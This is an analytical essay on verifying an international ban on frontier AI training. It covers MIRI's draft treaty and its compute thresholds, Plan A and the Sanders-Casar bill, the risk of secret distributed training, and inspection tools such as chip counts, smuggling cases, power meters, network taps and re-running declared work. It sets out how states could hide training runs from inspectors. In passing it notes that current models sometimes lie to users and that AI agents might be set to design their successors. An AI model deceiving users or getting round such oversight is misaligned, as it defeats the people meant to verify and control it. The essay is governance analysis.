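The compute used in training runs distributed over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At the end of 2025 the largest distributed runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Epoch calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but it doubts that these projects can gather enough chips this decade. If a halt stopped frontier runs from growing, distributed runs growing at the same rate would close a thousandfold gap in 2.3 years.

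But that growth comes from projects that recruit openly. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, asked the public to help simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak, it had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. An illegal project could not advertise for volunteers, so its size would depend on how many chips it could obtain in secret.

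### Twenty small sites

The most worrying arrangement for an inspector is a few dozen medium-sized sites controlled by one government. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips and using about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could probably hide each of these sites if it already had the chips. They argue that if splitting the run added 30% to the cost, a state intent on breaking an agreement could easily afford it. Epoch's rule suggests an increase closer to 80%, which is probably still affordable.

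All 20 sites would fall below the 10-megawatt line, although a single cluster with the same number of chips would be hard to hide. This is a good reason not to rely on satellites. But splitting up the chips also gives inspectors more chances to find some of them. If each site independently had a 10% chance of being exposed, there would be an 88% chance of exposing at least one. Finding one would show that the government was cheating and might lead investigators to the others. Splitting up the chips also wouldn't change the total number missing, so an accurate count would still reveal the problem.

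### Would an illicit network be exposed?

MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so somebody might also try to train a model on a network of thousands of groups of chips below that limit. The draft already forbids this, because it treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster. But inspectors who found one small group might have no way to prove that it belonged to anything larger.

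The draft tried to deal with this by counting machines as one cluster if they exchanged more than 25 gigabits a second. Hardly any connection outside a data centre is that fast, and developers considered slower ones impractical for training. That assumption is no longer safe, because participants in the Covenant-72B run managed with 0.5 gigabits a second for receiving data and 0.11 for sending it.

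As a fix, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that owners also be required to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The paper draws on a literature review and a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks. By the simulator's estimate, the rule would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many sites, tens of thousands in all.

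MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret, for several reasons. Governments would locate a very large share of all AI chips when the agreement began, leaving few to hide. Technicians would have to visit every site to set up and maintain the equipment, and any of them might report the operation. The United States and China could also inspect suspicious sites, and evidence from one might expose the rest.

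This argument is persuasive for a frontier-scale run with today's methods. A hundred thousand H100s in groups of 16 would occupy 6,250 sites, and five times as many chips would need about 31,000. It is hard to imagine any government running that many secret sites for months without a leak.

The argument is much weaker for smaller runs. The draft treaty forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, which about 100 H100s could do in a year at a third of their full speed. Even allowing for the losses from splitting the run, it would need only around ten sites, with few technicians who might talk and few places for inspectors to find. At present such a run would produce a model far behind the frontier, so missing it would not be a disaster. MIRI's confidence is therefore justified only as long as a dangerous model needs much more computing than the treaty permits, and better algorithms are steadily reducing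 the amount needed.

The memory limit is also less of a barrier than it would have been a few years ago. It works best against networks in which each site holds the whole model, and Avraham and colleagues have shown that a model can be split between sites. MIRI's simulator allows for this, which may be why the estimate is that the cost would double, not that training would be blocked outright. Consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis, are a further difficulty, since most of the machines in the Agora run had them. If such cards became good enough for dangerous training, governments would have to either leave them alone or monitor equipment in people's homes. Scher and Thiergart expect that informants or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone who tried to gather large numbers of the cards.

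### The people who would have to keep quiet

Nearly every account of how a hidden project would be discovered includes informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, since well-hidden or scattered chips would be hard to find this way. It relies more on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These don't depend on how the chips are arranged, because someone who knows about 20 small sites can report them as easily as one large one.

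Training a frontier model has involved a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named in their papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres, and the staff of suppliers.

A simple calculation shows how much the number matters. Suppose that each of N people has the same small chance p of reporting the project in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that the secret lasts the year is

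(1 − p)^N

If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing the project, a project with 287 people has a 75% chance of staying secret for a year, and one with 1,254 people has a 29% chance. Over five years, the smaller project's chance drops to 24%. With 10,000 people, the secret would almost certainly come out within a year.

Nobody knows p, though, and it matters as much as N. If p is 0.01%, the project with 1,254 people has an 88% chance of lasting the year. A state would try to keep p low by choosing people it trusted and watching them closely, and some states have kept large weapons programmes secret for years. Many workers would also know too little to report anything. A technician who looks after one small group of chips may not know that it is part of a training run, so MIRI's tens of thousands of sites would not mean tens of thousands of potential informants. Baker and colleagues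 say it is unclear how effective these methods are, and that their effectiveness depends on the loyalty of the people involved.

Governments could raise p. Under the programmes that Baker and colleagues describe, employees would regularly meet inspectors in person, could report violations anonymously and might receive a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff on a narrow list of agreed subjects and look for inconsistencies in their answers. More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them. Reporting programmes and interviews can start sooner than chip monitoring, because many of the devices for monitoring chips don't exist yet. However, regular meetings and interviews need the cooperation of the country under inspection.

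Intelligence agencies can work without that cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But other countries can't easily check a spy agency's claims, and they may suspect a rival of inventing evidence. Baker and colleagues think countries with weak intelligence services could still rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other's cheating.

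If AI agents replaced most of the staff and left a team of 30, and each person had a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret within a year, there would be a 97% chance that nobody revealed it in that time. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could be required to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Somebody could remove this behaviour, but that person would then know about the violation and might report it.

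They also expect people to remain as managers, builders and maintenance staff even if AI does all the engineering, which would make a large project harder to hide. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a site with 100,000 chips would need attention every half hour, day and night, so many technicians would know it existed. A site with 1,000 chips would have a failure about every two days, and a couple of people could look after it.

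## What would a prohibition have to contain?

Inspectors are unlikely to find a hidden site with a hundred chips and two technicians. A prohibition therefore has to ensure that a site that small can't train anything dangerous, and it has to bring nearly all larger groups of chips under inspection. The most detailed attempt to write such rules is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fifteen-article draft treaty from November 2025. MIRI calls the draft's numbers best guesses that need more study, but they show how the parts of a ban depend on one another.

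### What MIRI's draft would forbid

The draft treaty's rules depend on the size of the training run. Anybody could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show officials the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. Training could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, had approved it in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list, and officials could ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model's abilities worried them. Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal, though the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

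MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so the draft limits compute instead. It sets the threshold for the ban at 10^24 FLOP because that is slightly below what models near the state of the art had used by August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. The gap is meant to allow for better training methods, but if methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP can match DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

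A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had released many of them openly, so no treaty could stop people from running them. Without the stricter limit, somebody could take a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and legally add almost 10^24 more. Post-training can improve a model a great deal, as OpenAI's o3 showed, and it is uncertain whether 10^23 FLOP is low enough to prevent large improvements to a strong model from 2026.

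The draft focuses on training and mostly does not restrict the use of existing models. MIRI warns that this works only if the halt comes before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run, or one that can automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control how people use finished models, which is more intrusive. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so a treaty signed now might need some of those controls from the start.

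### How the limits fit together

Officials can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. It also estimates that one H100 does the work of three to ten ordinary PCs, so the limit is equivalent to 48 to 160 PCs.

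People could still train models on clusters below the limit, but slowly. At 40% of their full speed on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

and they need 10^24 / (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to reach the level at which training becomes illegal. MIRI's own figure is two years, because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Two years is the safer figure for judging the draft, which counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation.

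| Limit in the draft | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, ban on further training of old models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP, ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

Slow hardware protects only the highest limit well. Someone with an undeclared cluster could pass the monitoring threshold in a week or two, which MIRI can accept because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The middle row of the table is more worrying, because in a few months the same cluster could give a powerful open model more extra training than the treaty allows, and nobody would have a reason to visit the building. The draft allows for lowering the hardware limit, perhaps to 8 H100s, but this would only double the times in the table.

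A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. MIRI expects clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. A limit of 16 is already well below what foreign inspectors could find for themselves, so the draft depends on each government to search its own territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

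The same system would cover new chips, and monitors would follow them from the factory to the data centre. Members would not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join. The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a country that joined, built a chip factory and then left could supply itself for much longer. The council that runs the treaty could also cap the number of chips produced each year. Separate articles ban research that would make training cheaper and cover how inspectors would check what the chips are being used for.

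MIRI considered going further and getting rid of AI chips altogether. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give other countries plenty of time to react. If the chips are kept, that country could start training almost at once. MIRI chose to keep them so that people could go on using today's AI, even though other countries would have much less warning of a violation.

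### Who decides and who enforces

An executive council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if all members agreed. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. If the limits suddenly looked too high, the director-general could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

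This last rule seems to be a weakness. Methods will probably improve somewhat even under a research ban, so the limits will have to come down, and a government could block this by withholding its consent. The European Commission can update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI law more easily, without a full vote of the parliament (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*). But it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing giving an international official that much power over its own industry.

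The treaty would also need nearly every other country to join. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but most countries do not recognize it as a state. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

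A government accused of cheating would have five days to answer. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members could restrict trade, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could attack the facility by cyber or military means, as long as they explained their reasons publicly, limited the harm to others and stopped once the project stopped. The draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so members would not have to prove a project's purpose. A country would have to give a year's notice before leaving, and the others could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Whether these threats would deter a great power depends more on politics than on the treaty's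 wording.

### Other ways to draw the line

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to give governments a "pause button", a set of controls that could stop large training runs when needed. They do not clearly commit to a ceiling, but mention 10^25 FLOP, which regulators often propose as the threshold for closer scrutiny. The matching figure for cluster speed is 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, which is over 6,000 times MIRI's limit. They compare good enforcement to income tax, which most employees can't evade because employers deduct it from their wages. Similarly, Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips and suppliers to make forbidden runs impossible, so that governments rarely need to punish one. A panel of experts would revise the ceiling regularly. If a new model matched an older one's scores on a broad set of tests with less compute, the panel could lower the ceiling accordingly.

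Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*, would require licences from 10^25 FLOP and ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. Most of today's industry could continue under licence. If Nesov's guess of 1.5×10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's next model is right, the ban would narrowly cover that model.

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe. Plan A lets companies keep developing better models under a gradually rising ceiling, whereas MIRI would hold training at a fixed level.

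Plan A's rules for hardware resemble MIRI's. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections, and either government would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Even the missing 1.5% could matter, since it would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counts. If one hidden project had all of them, and each was as fast as an H100, the project could do about 3×10^27 FLOP in a year at a third of full speed, though the chips would more likely be scattered among many owners.

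MIRI's plan would forbid research on more efficient training, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish their methods, so that no company or country could get far ahead of the rest. From 2030, Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Publishing methods should reduce the danger that one company ends up with all the power, but it would also make those methods available to anyone who had hidden some chips.

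In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

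*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by what a system can do and mentions no amount of compute. A system would count if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", if it could easily be modified to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human abilities. A court could reasonably conclude that the permanent ban covered such a model.

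Roll Call also reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. MIRI notes that current models sometimes lie to their users, so the clause might also cover models now on sale. Unlike a compute threshold, an ability-based ban would still apply if someone found a way to train the same model with less compute. But officials can test a model's abilities only once it exists, which may be too late. The pause and the advance plans would partly make up for this.

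The bill is also limited to one country, though it would direct the government to seek international agreements. The AI researcher Gary Marcus is open to a temporary pause, even one of several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). If MIRI's estimate of a six-month lead is about right, a ban by one country would need foreign partners very soon.

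| Proposal | Where the ban begins | Lighter controls | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring from 10^22 | Prevent superintelligence, for decades if necessary |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A ceiling that experts revise | Closer scrutiny from about 10^25 | Be able to pause |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Licences from 10^25 | Stop the largest runs |
| Plan A | Above a ceiling that rises over time | Inspection and published methods | Delay superintelligence to 2040 |
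| Sanders and Casar | Human-level ability across many tasks | Federal approval before release | Ban superintelligence permanently |

### Why the thresholds differ a thousandfold

No experiment has shown how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so every threshold is partly a guess. MIRI thinks a limit that is too high could be fatal, while one that is too low would only forgo some benefits, so it chose a number below the 2025 frontier. A limit of 10^27 makes sense to someone who thinks existing models are tolerable and wants to stop more powerful ones.

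The choice of compute limit also determines what inspectors have to look for. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 100,000 H100s for a year, while a run of 10^24 takes only about 100. The higher limit is therefore far easier to enforce, and it doesn't affect universities or most companies. But it permits much more capable models, and more of them as methods improve.

Better methods also make the gap between the proposals smaller than it looks. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will fall a thousandfold in 6.3 years; if it falls sixfold a year, that takes 3.9 years. If research continued at those rates, a developer who obeyed MIRI's limit could, in four to six years, build a model as good as one that takes 10^27 FLOP today. Efficiency may improve more slowly at small scale, but the main effect of a low limit is still to add a few years of delay. Any fixed limit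 would have to be either revised regularly or combined with a halt to research.

### Would it mean mass surveillance?

Many people object less to the thresholds than to the powers a government would need to enforce them. Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that the rules would apply to a few large firms and that other industries already follow similar ones.

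Alexander's main comparison is with Xanax, an anxiety drug that the United States regulates because it is addictive. Its manufacturers and the pharmacies that buy it must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. Doctors and patients find this very annoying, and there are occasional shortages. But a month's supply still costs about $14, and people who don't deal with the drug hardly notice the rules. Chip factories should be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, which the steady fall in the price of computing would soon cancel out. The chip industry, which now has about an average amount of regulation, would become one of the most heavily regulated. The Trump administration introduced many comparable checks on chip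 buyers in January 2026, and hardly anyone objected.

This is a good answer to the claim that governments would have to spy on everybody. The comparison is weaker on how much cheating each system can tolerate. The rules on Xanax are worth having even though some of it reaches the black market, but MIRI writes that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. The less leakage a government will accept, the harder it has to search for whatever is missing, and Alexander acknowledges that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and drug cartels. Chips are closer to Xanax than to cocaine because only a handful of factories in the world can produce the best ones, so criminals can't make them in secret.

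The reply also covers only hardware. Under MIRI's draft, governments would monitor researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. They are a tiny share of the population, but the state would monitor their work, probably for decades.

### Would it concentrate power?

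A regime can leave ordinary people alone and still give too much power to whoever runs it. Under MIRI's draft, a university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need the consent of both an American and a Chinese inspector. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments could eventually switch off each other's AI data centres, which by then might be running much of each country's economy.

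MIRI accepts that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, and proposes to limit the danger through shared control, narrow authority and openness. Its main defence is that the alternative is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This defence is convincing if superintelligence is close. Someone who expects it to take fifty years, or never to arrive, would think the treaty creates a real danger now to prevent a hypothetical one.

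Plan A tries harder to spread power. It forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute. Alexander is less optimistic. A government might adopt the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, and leave out the duty to publish methods, which is meant to offset that. This seems quite likely, because the two rules appeal to different people and a legislature can pass one without the other.

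### When ordinary computers are enough

Alexander's reply depends on phones and home computers being nearly useless for training frontier models, as they are now. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and nobody could arrange that secretly. Alexander concedes that this could change if people owned much more hardware. At current growth rates, the total computing power of consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s. Governments might then have to cap production of these devices or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, but neither measure would require people to have a licence for a laptop.

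But cheaper training could cause the same problem much sooner than growing laptop sales would. If the compute needed to match today's frontier models fell threefold a year, the 5 to 10% would shrink to about 1% or less in two years, and to 0.1% or less in a little over four. Redesigned chips would not help much by then, because people would still own the old ones.

MIRI's hardware limit would also have to fall threefold a year to give the same protection while training methods improve threefold a year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would reach the level of a single ordinary PC in three and a half to four and a half years. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor consumer computers and thinks it would be wrong to try, which is why its proposal also bans research. If governments can stop people from finding more efficient training methods, they have to watch some tens of thousands of specialists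 and a limited number of buildings. Otherwise, they will eventually have to choose between giving up the ban and inspecting people's homes.

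## Could AI chips be tracked and their use checked?

The detailed proposals for a ban assume that governments can find out who has the AI chips and what the chips are computing. Factory records, sales records and site visits can show where a chip is, and much of this work is ordinary accounting. Checking what a chip is computing is harder, because its owner often has commercial or military reasons to keep that secret.

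### A handful of suppliers

Only a few companies can do each step in making a leading AI chip. Besides ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's processors, making one requires high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked so that data reaches the processor quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. The processor and memory are then joined on a single base, a step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does much of this as well.

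Inspectors could count parts and chips at every step of production and compare the results. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so if the memory makers sold five million stacks for H100s, there can't be more than a million H100s, even if other records list more. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that governments force the leading producers to hand over detailed production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the total with the number of chips that known projects declare.

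Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors physically check random samples of chips, from the factory until someone destroys them. Sampling can reveal a fairly small diversion. Suppose 10,000 of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China had gone to a secret site. If inspectors picked 300 serial numbers at random from the factory lists and asked to see those chips, the chance that at least one would be missing is

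1 − (1 − 10,000/1,120,000)^300 ≈ 93%

A single missing chip wouldn't prove much, since owners lose and scrap equipment, but it would give inspectors a reason to ask for more.

The calculation assumes that the list of chips is complete. For chips made by TSMC, a government could compare the list with the records of suppliers in several countries. But China also makes its own AI chips, designed by Huawei and others, and foreign inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories to trust the count. The list could also miss chips sold before an agreement. These matter less as newer, faster chips outnumber them, but they would stay important for longer if a halt also capped chip production.

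### What smugglers have managed

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

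At $30,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 H100s. The true number would be lower, because a server's price includes other parts. But even 60,000 chips running at a third of full speed could do about 6×10^26 FLOP in a year, more than enough to train most of this year's Claude models.

In a second case, involving servers worth over $300 million, federal agents arrested the head of a California technology company. Prosecutors allege that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). By the same rough arithmetic, the servers would contain up to 10,000 chips, about as many as the smallest cluster that satellites find reliably. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes similar methods in five prosecutions, including relabelled goods and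 buyers that looked like legitimate companies. Total smuggling could be much larger, because these cases include only schemes that investigators discovered.

This smuggling is evidence against any plan that relies on sales records alone, since smugglers falsified those records. It is weaker evidence against a treaty. Export controls are one country's rules about who may buy a chip, and the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce them. Under a treaty that China had signed, inspectors could ask to see the chip years after the sale. A smuggler would have to explain where it had gone, and false sales papers wouldn't be enough.

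A chip could also help show where it is. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers at known locations send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That is enough to show that a chip sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur is not in Shanghai. The chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the method fails if someone extracts the key. The method probably requires new chips with better security, or a second processor added to existing ones.

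A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, though. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A customer who leases a chip can use it from another country without moving it, so inspectors also need to know what the chip is computing.

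### Four ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues divide the problem according to how a government or company might break a rule. It could

- describe its computing falsely, for example by calling a training run a weather forecast,
- describe a forbidden activity honestly and hope that nobody notices,
- use declared chips for work it doesn't declare, or
- use chips that it has not declared at all.

A cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a secret job in a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding an undeclared data centre, the cheat would use an undeclared one, and better meters in declared centres would hardly improve the odds of catching it. The value of checks on known chips is therefore limited by how well inspectors can find hidden ones.

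Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which would in principle cover all four kinds of cheating. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three are network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, and security features built into the chips. If one layer failed, another might still catch the violation. For example, a colleague could report someone who sabotaged a sensor.

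The main difficulty is proving compliance without revealing secrets. A government that let inspectors see everything could easily prove that it was complying, but it would also give away its companies' methods and perhaps military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. It deliberately assumes that the tradeoff will be severe, that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. It still concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres after five years of serious work, though they can't today.

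### Inspectors in the data centre and the laboratory

Inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately, to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras designed to show if they have been tampered with, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar ones for data centres. They also suggest inspecting buildings during construction, as the agency does, to make sure that there are no hidden rooms. These measures would reveal very little about a company's methods, but they would show only that the chips are there, not what they are computing.

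AI Frontiers proposes going much further with what it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside the staff of leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could read internal messages, work logs and code, and see which jobs were using the most computing power, but they couldn't change anything. Most AI companies already record this information, so giving inspectors access would require little new technology. AI agents could search the records and pass anything suspicious to a person.

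Such inspectors could enforce rules that can't be checked by measuring power use. They could check what a large computing job was for and stop it if AI agents were using it to design their successors. They could also enforce limits on post-training by testing a model before and after, and by reading the training data to see which skills it was meant to improve. For instance, a rule might allow training that makes a model harder to misuse but forbid training that makes it much better at coding. According to AI Frontiers, such inspections could sustain a slowdown for many years while engineers develop better tools.

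The commentary is convincing on technical readiness. Anthropic already lets outside evaluators in, but both they and the company are American. Giving a rival government's inspectors the same access would expose nearly everything a company knows about building AI.

AI Frontiers replies that this wouldn't change much, because employees move between companies and spies can already steal a lot. Anthropic seems to think its secrets are better protected than that, since it redacted much of METR's evidence to keep them. Spying is also slow and uncertain, whereas an inspector with access to the code could learn in an afternoon how a training method works. AI Frontiers compares its plan to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads on each other's bases, but counting warheads doesn't teach an inspector how to build better ones.

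Inspectors would also depend on records the company produces. A government helping the company cheat could move the forbidden work to another team whose logs the inspectors never saw. Whole-lab inspection therefore provides strong evidence about the inspected laboratory, but somebody still has to account for the rest of the country's chips.

### Power meters and network taps

Measuring the electricity chips use reveals much less than reading a company's code. Chips draw more power when they do more computing, so a meter roughly measures how much they do. Inspectors would compare the reading with what the declared jobs should need. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors would be suspicious if a job ran more slowly than necessary, if the chips used more power than it required, or if the detailed pattern of power use didn't match the job.

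The difficulty is the margin of error. At a third of its full speed, one H100 does about 10^22 FLOP in a year. If inspectors monitor N chips and cannot account for a fraction e of their work, the unexplained computing amounts to

e × N × 10^22 FLOP a year

A 5% error at a site with 10,000 chips could leave 5×10^24 FLOP undetected, five times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. A 1% error across the 1.12 million chips attributed to China could leave about 10^26 FLOP undetected.

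More precise measurement might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The sensors could be simple, but researchers have not yet worked out how to reliably estimate from the outside how much computing a chip has done. Power use can also give some indication of whether chips are training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart expect telling the two apart to be difficult if a government is trying to mislead the inspectors, though temporary access to the code would help.

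Network taps provide more detail by copying a random sample of the data that chips send to each other. Inspectors then check whether the sample fits the declared job. The best place for a tap is between individual chips, but those links are often proprietary or packaged with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment. Taps further away are easier to install but capture less. If the data is encrypted, inspectors need the key.

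The data centre's owner would worry that a tap could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design. Each side could scan the devices and take some apart to check that nobody had added anything. Harack and colleagues think that off-chip devices might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy, because sensors and taps don't need the most advanced manufacturing. But they add that the cost and difficulty of using network devices on a large scale are still unknown.

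Another method limits the network instead of monitoring it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. Training a model together with chips outside the group would require sending much more data, about 144 gigabytes for each ordinary exchange if the model has 72 billion parameters and uses 16 bits per number. Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes.

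This was one of the most promising ideas of 2024, but distributed training has since improved. Projects such as Covenant-72B now compress the data they exchange so heavily that a limit based on older methods may be too generous. A group of 128 H100s could also do about 1.3×10^24 FLOP by itself in a year, which is over MIRI's compute limit. The groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would need another way to check what happened inside them.

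### Re-running the declared work

Suppose a developer says that its chips spent a month training a permitted model. Inspectors can test this by repeating part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the code and data for each stretch of training. Inspectors choose some stretches at random, rerun each one from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the result matches the copy saved at its end.

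If the developer divided the run into 1,000 stretches and invented 50 of them to cover up other work, re-running 60 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching an invented one. That would take 6% of the original computing. If the developer had invented only five, the same check would succeed about a quarter of the time.

Inspectors would collect cryptographic commitments while the work was going on, so that the developer could not change its account later. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. It reveals nothing about the file's contents, but even a small change to the file would produce a different string. When the developer presents the file, the inspectors can confirm that it is the original.

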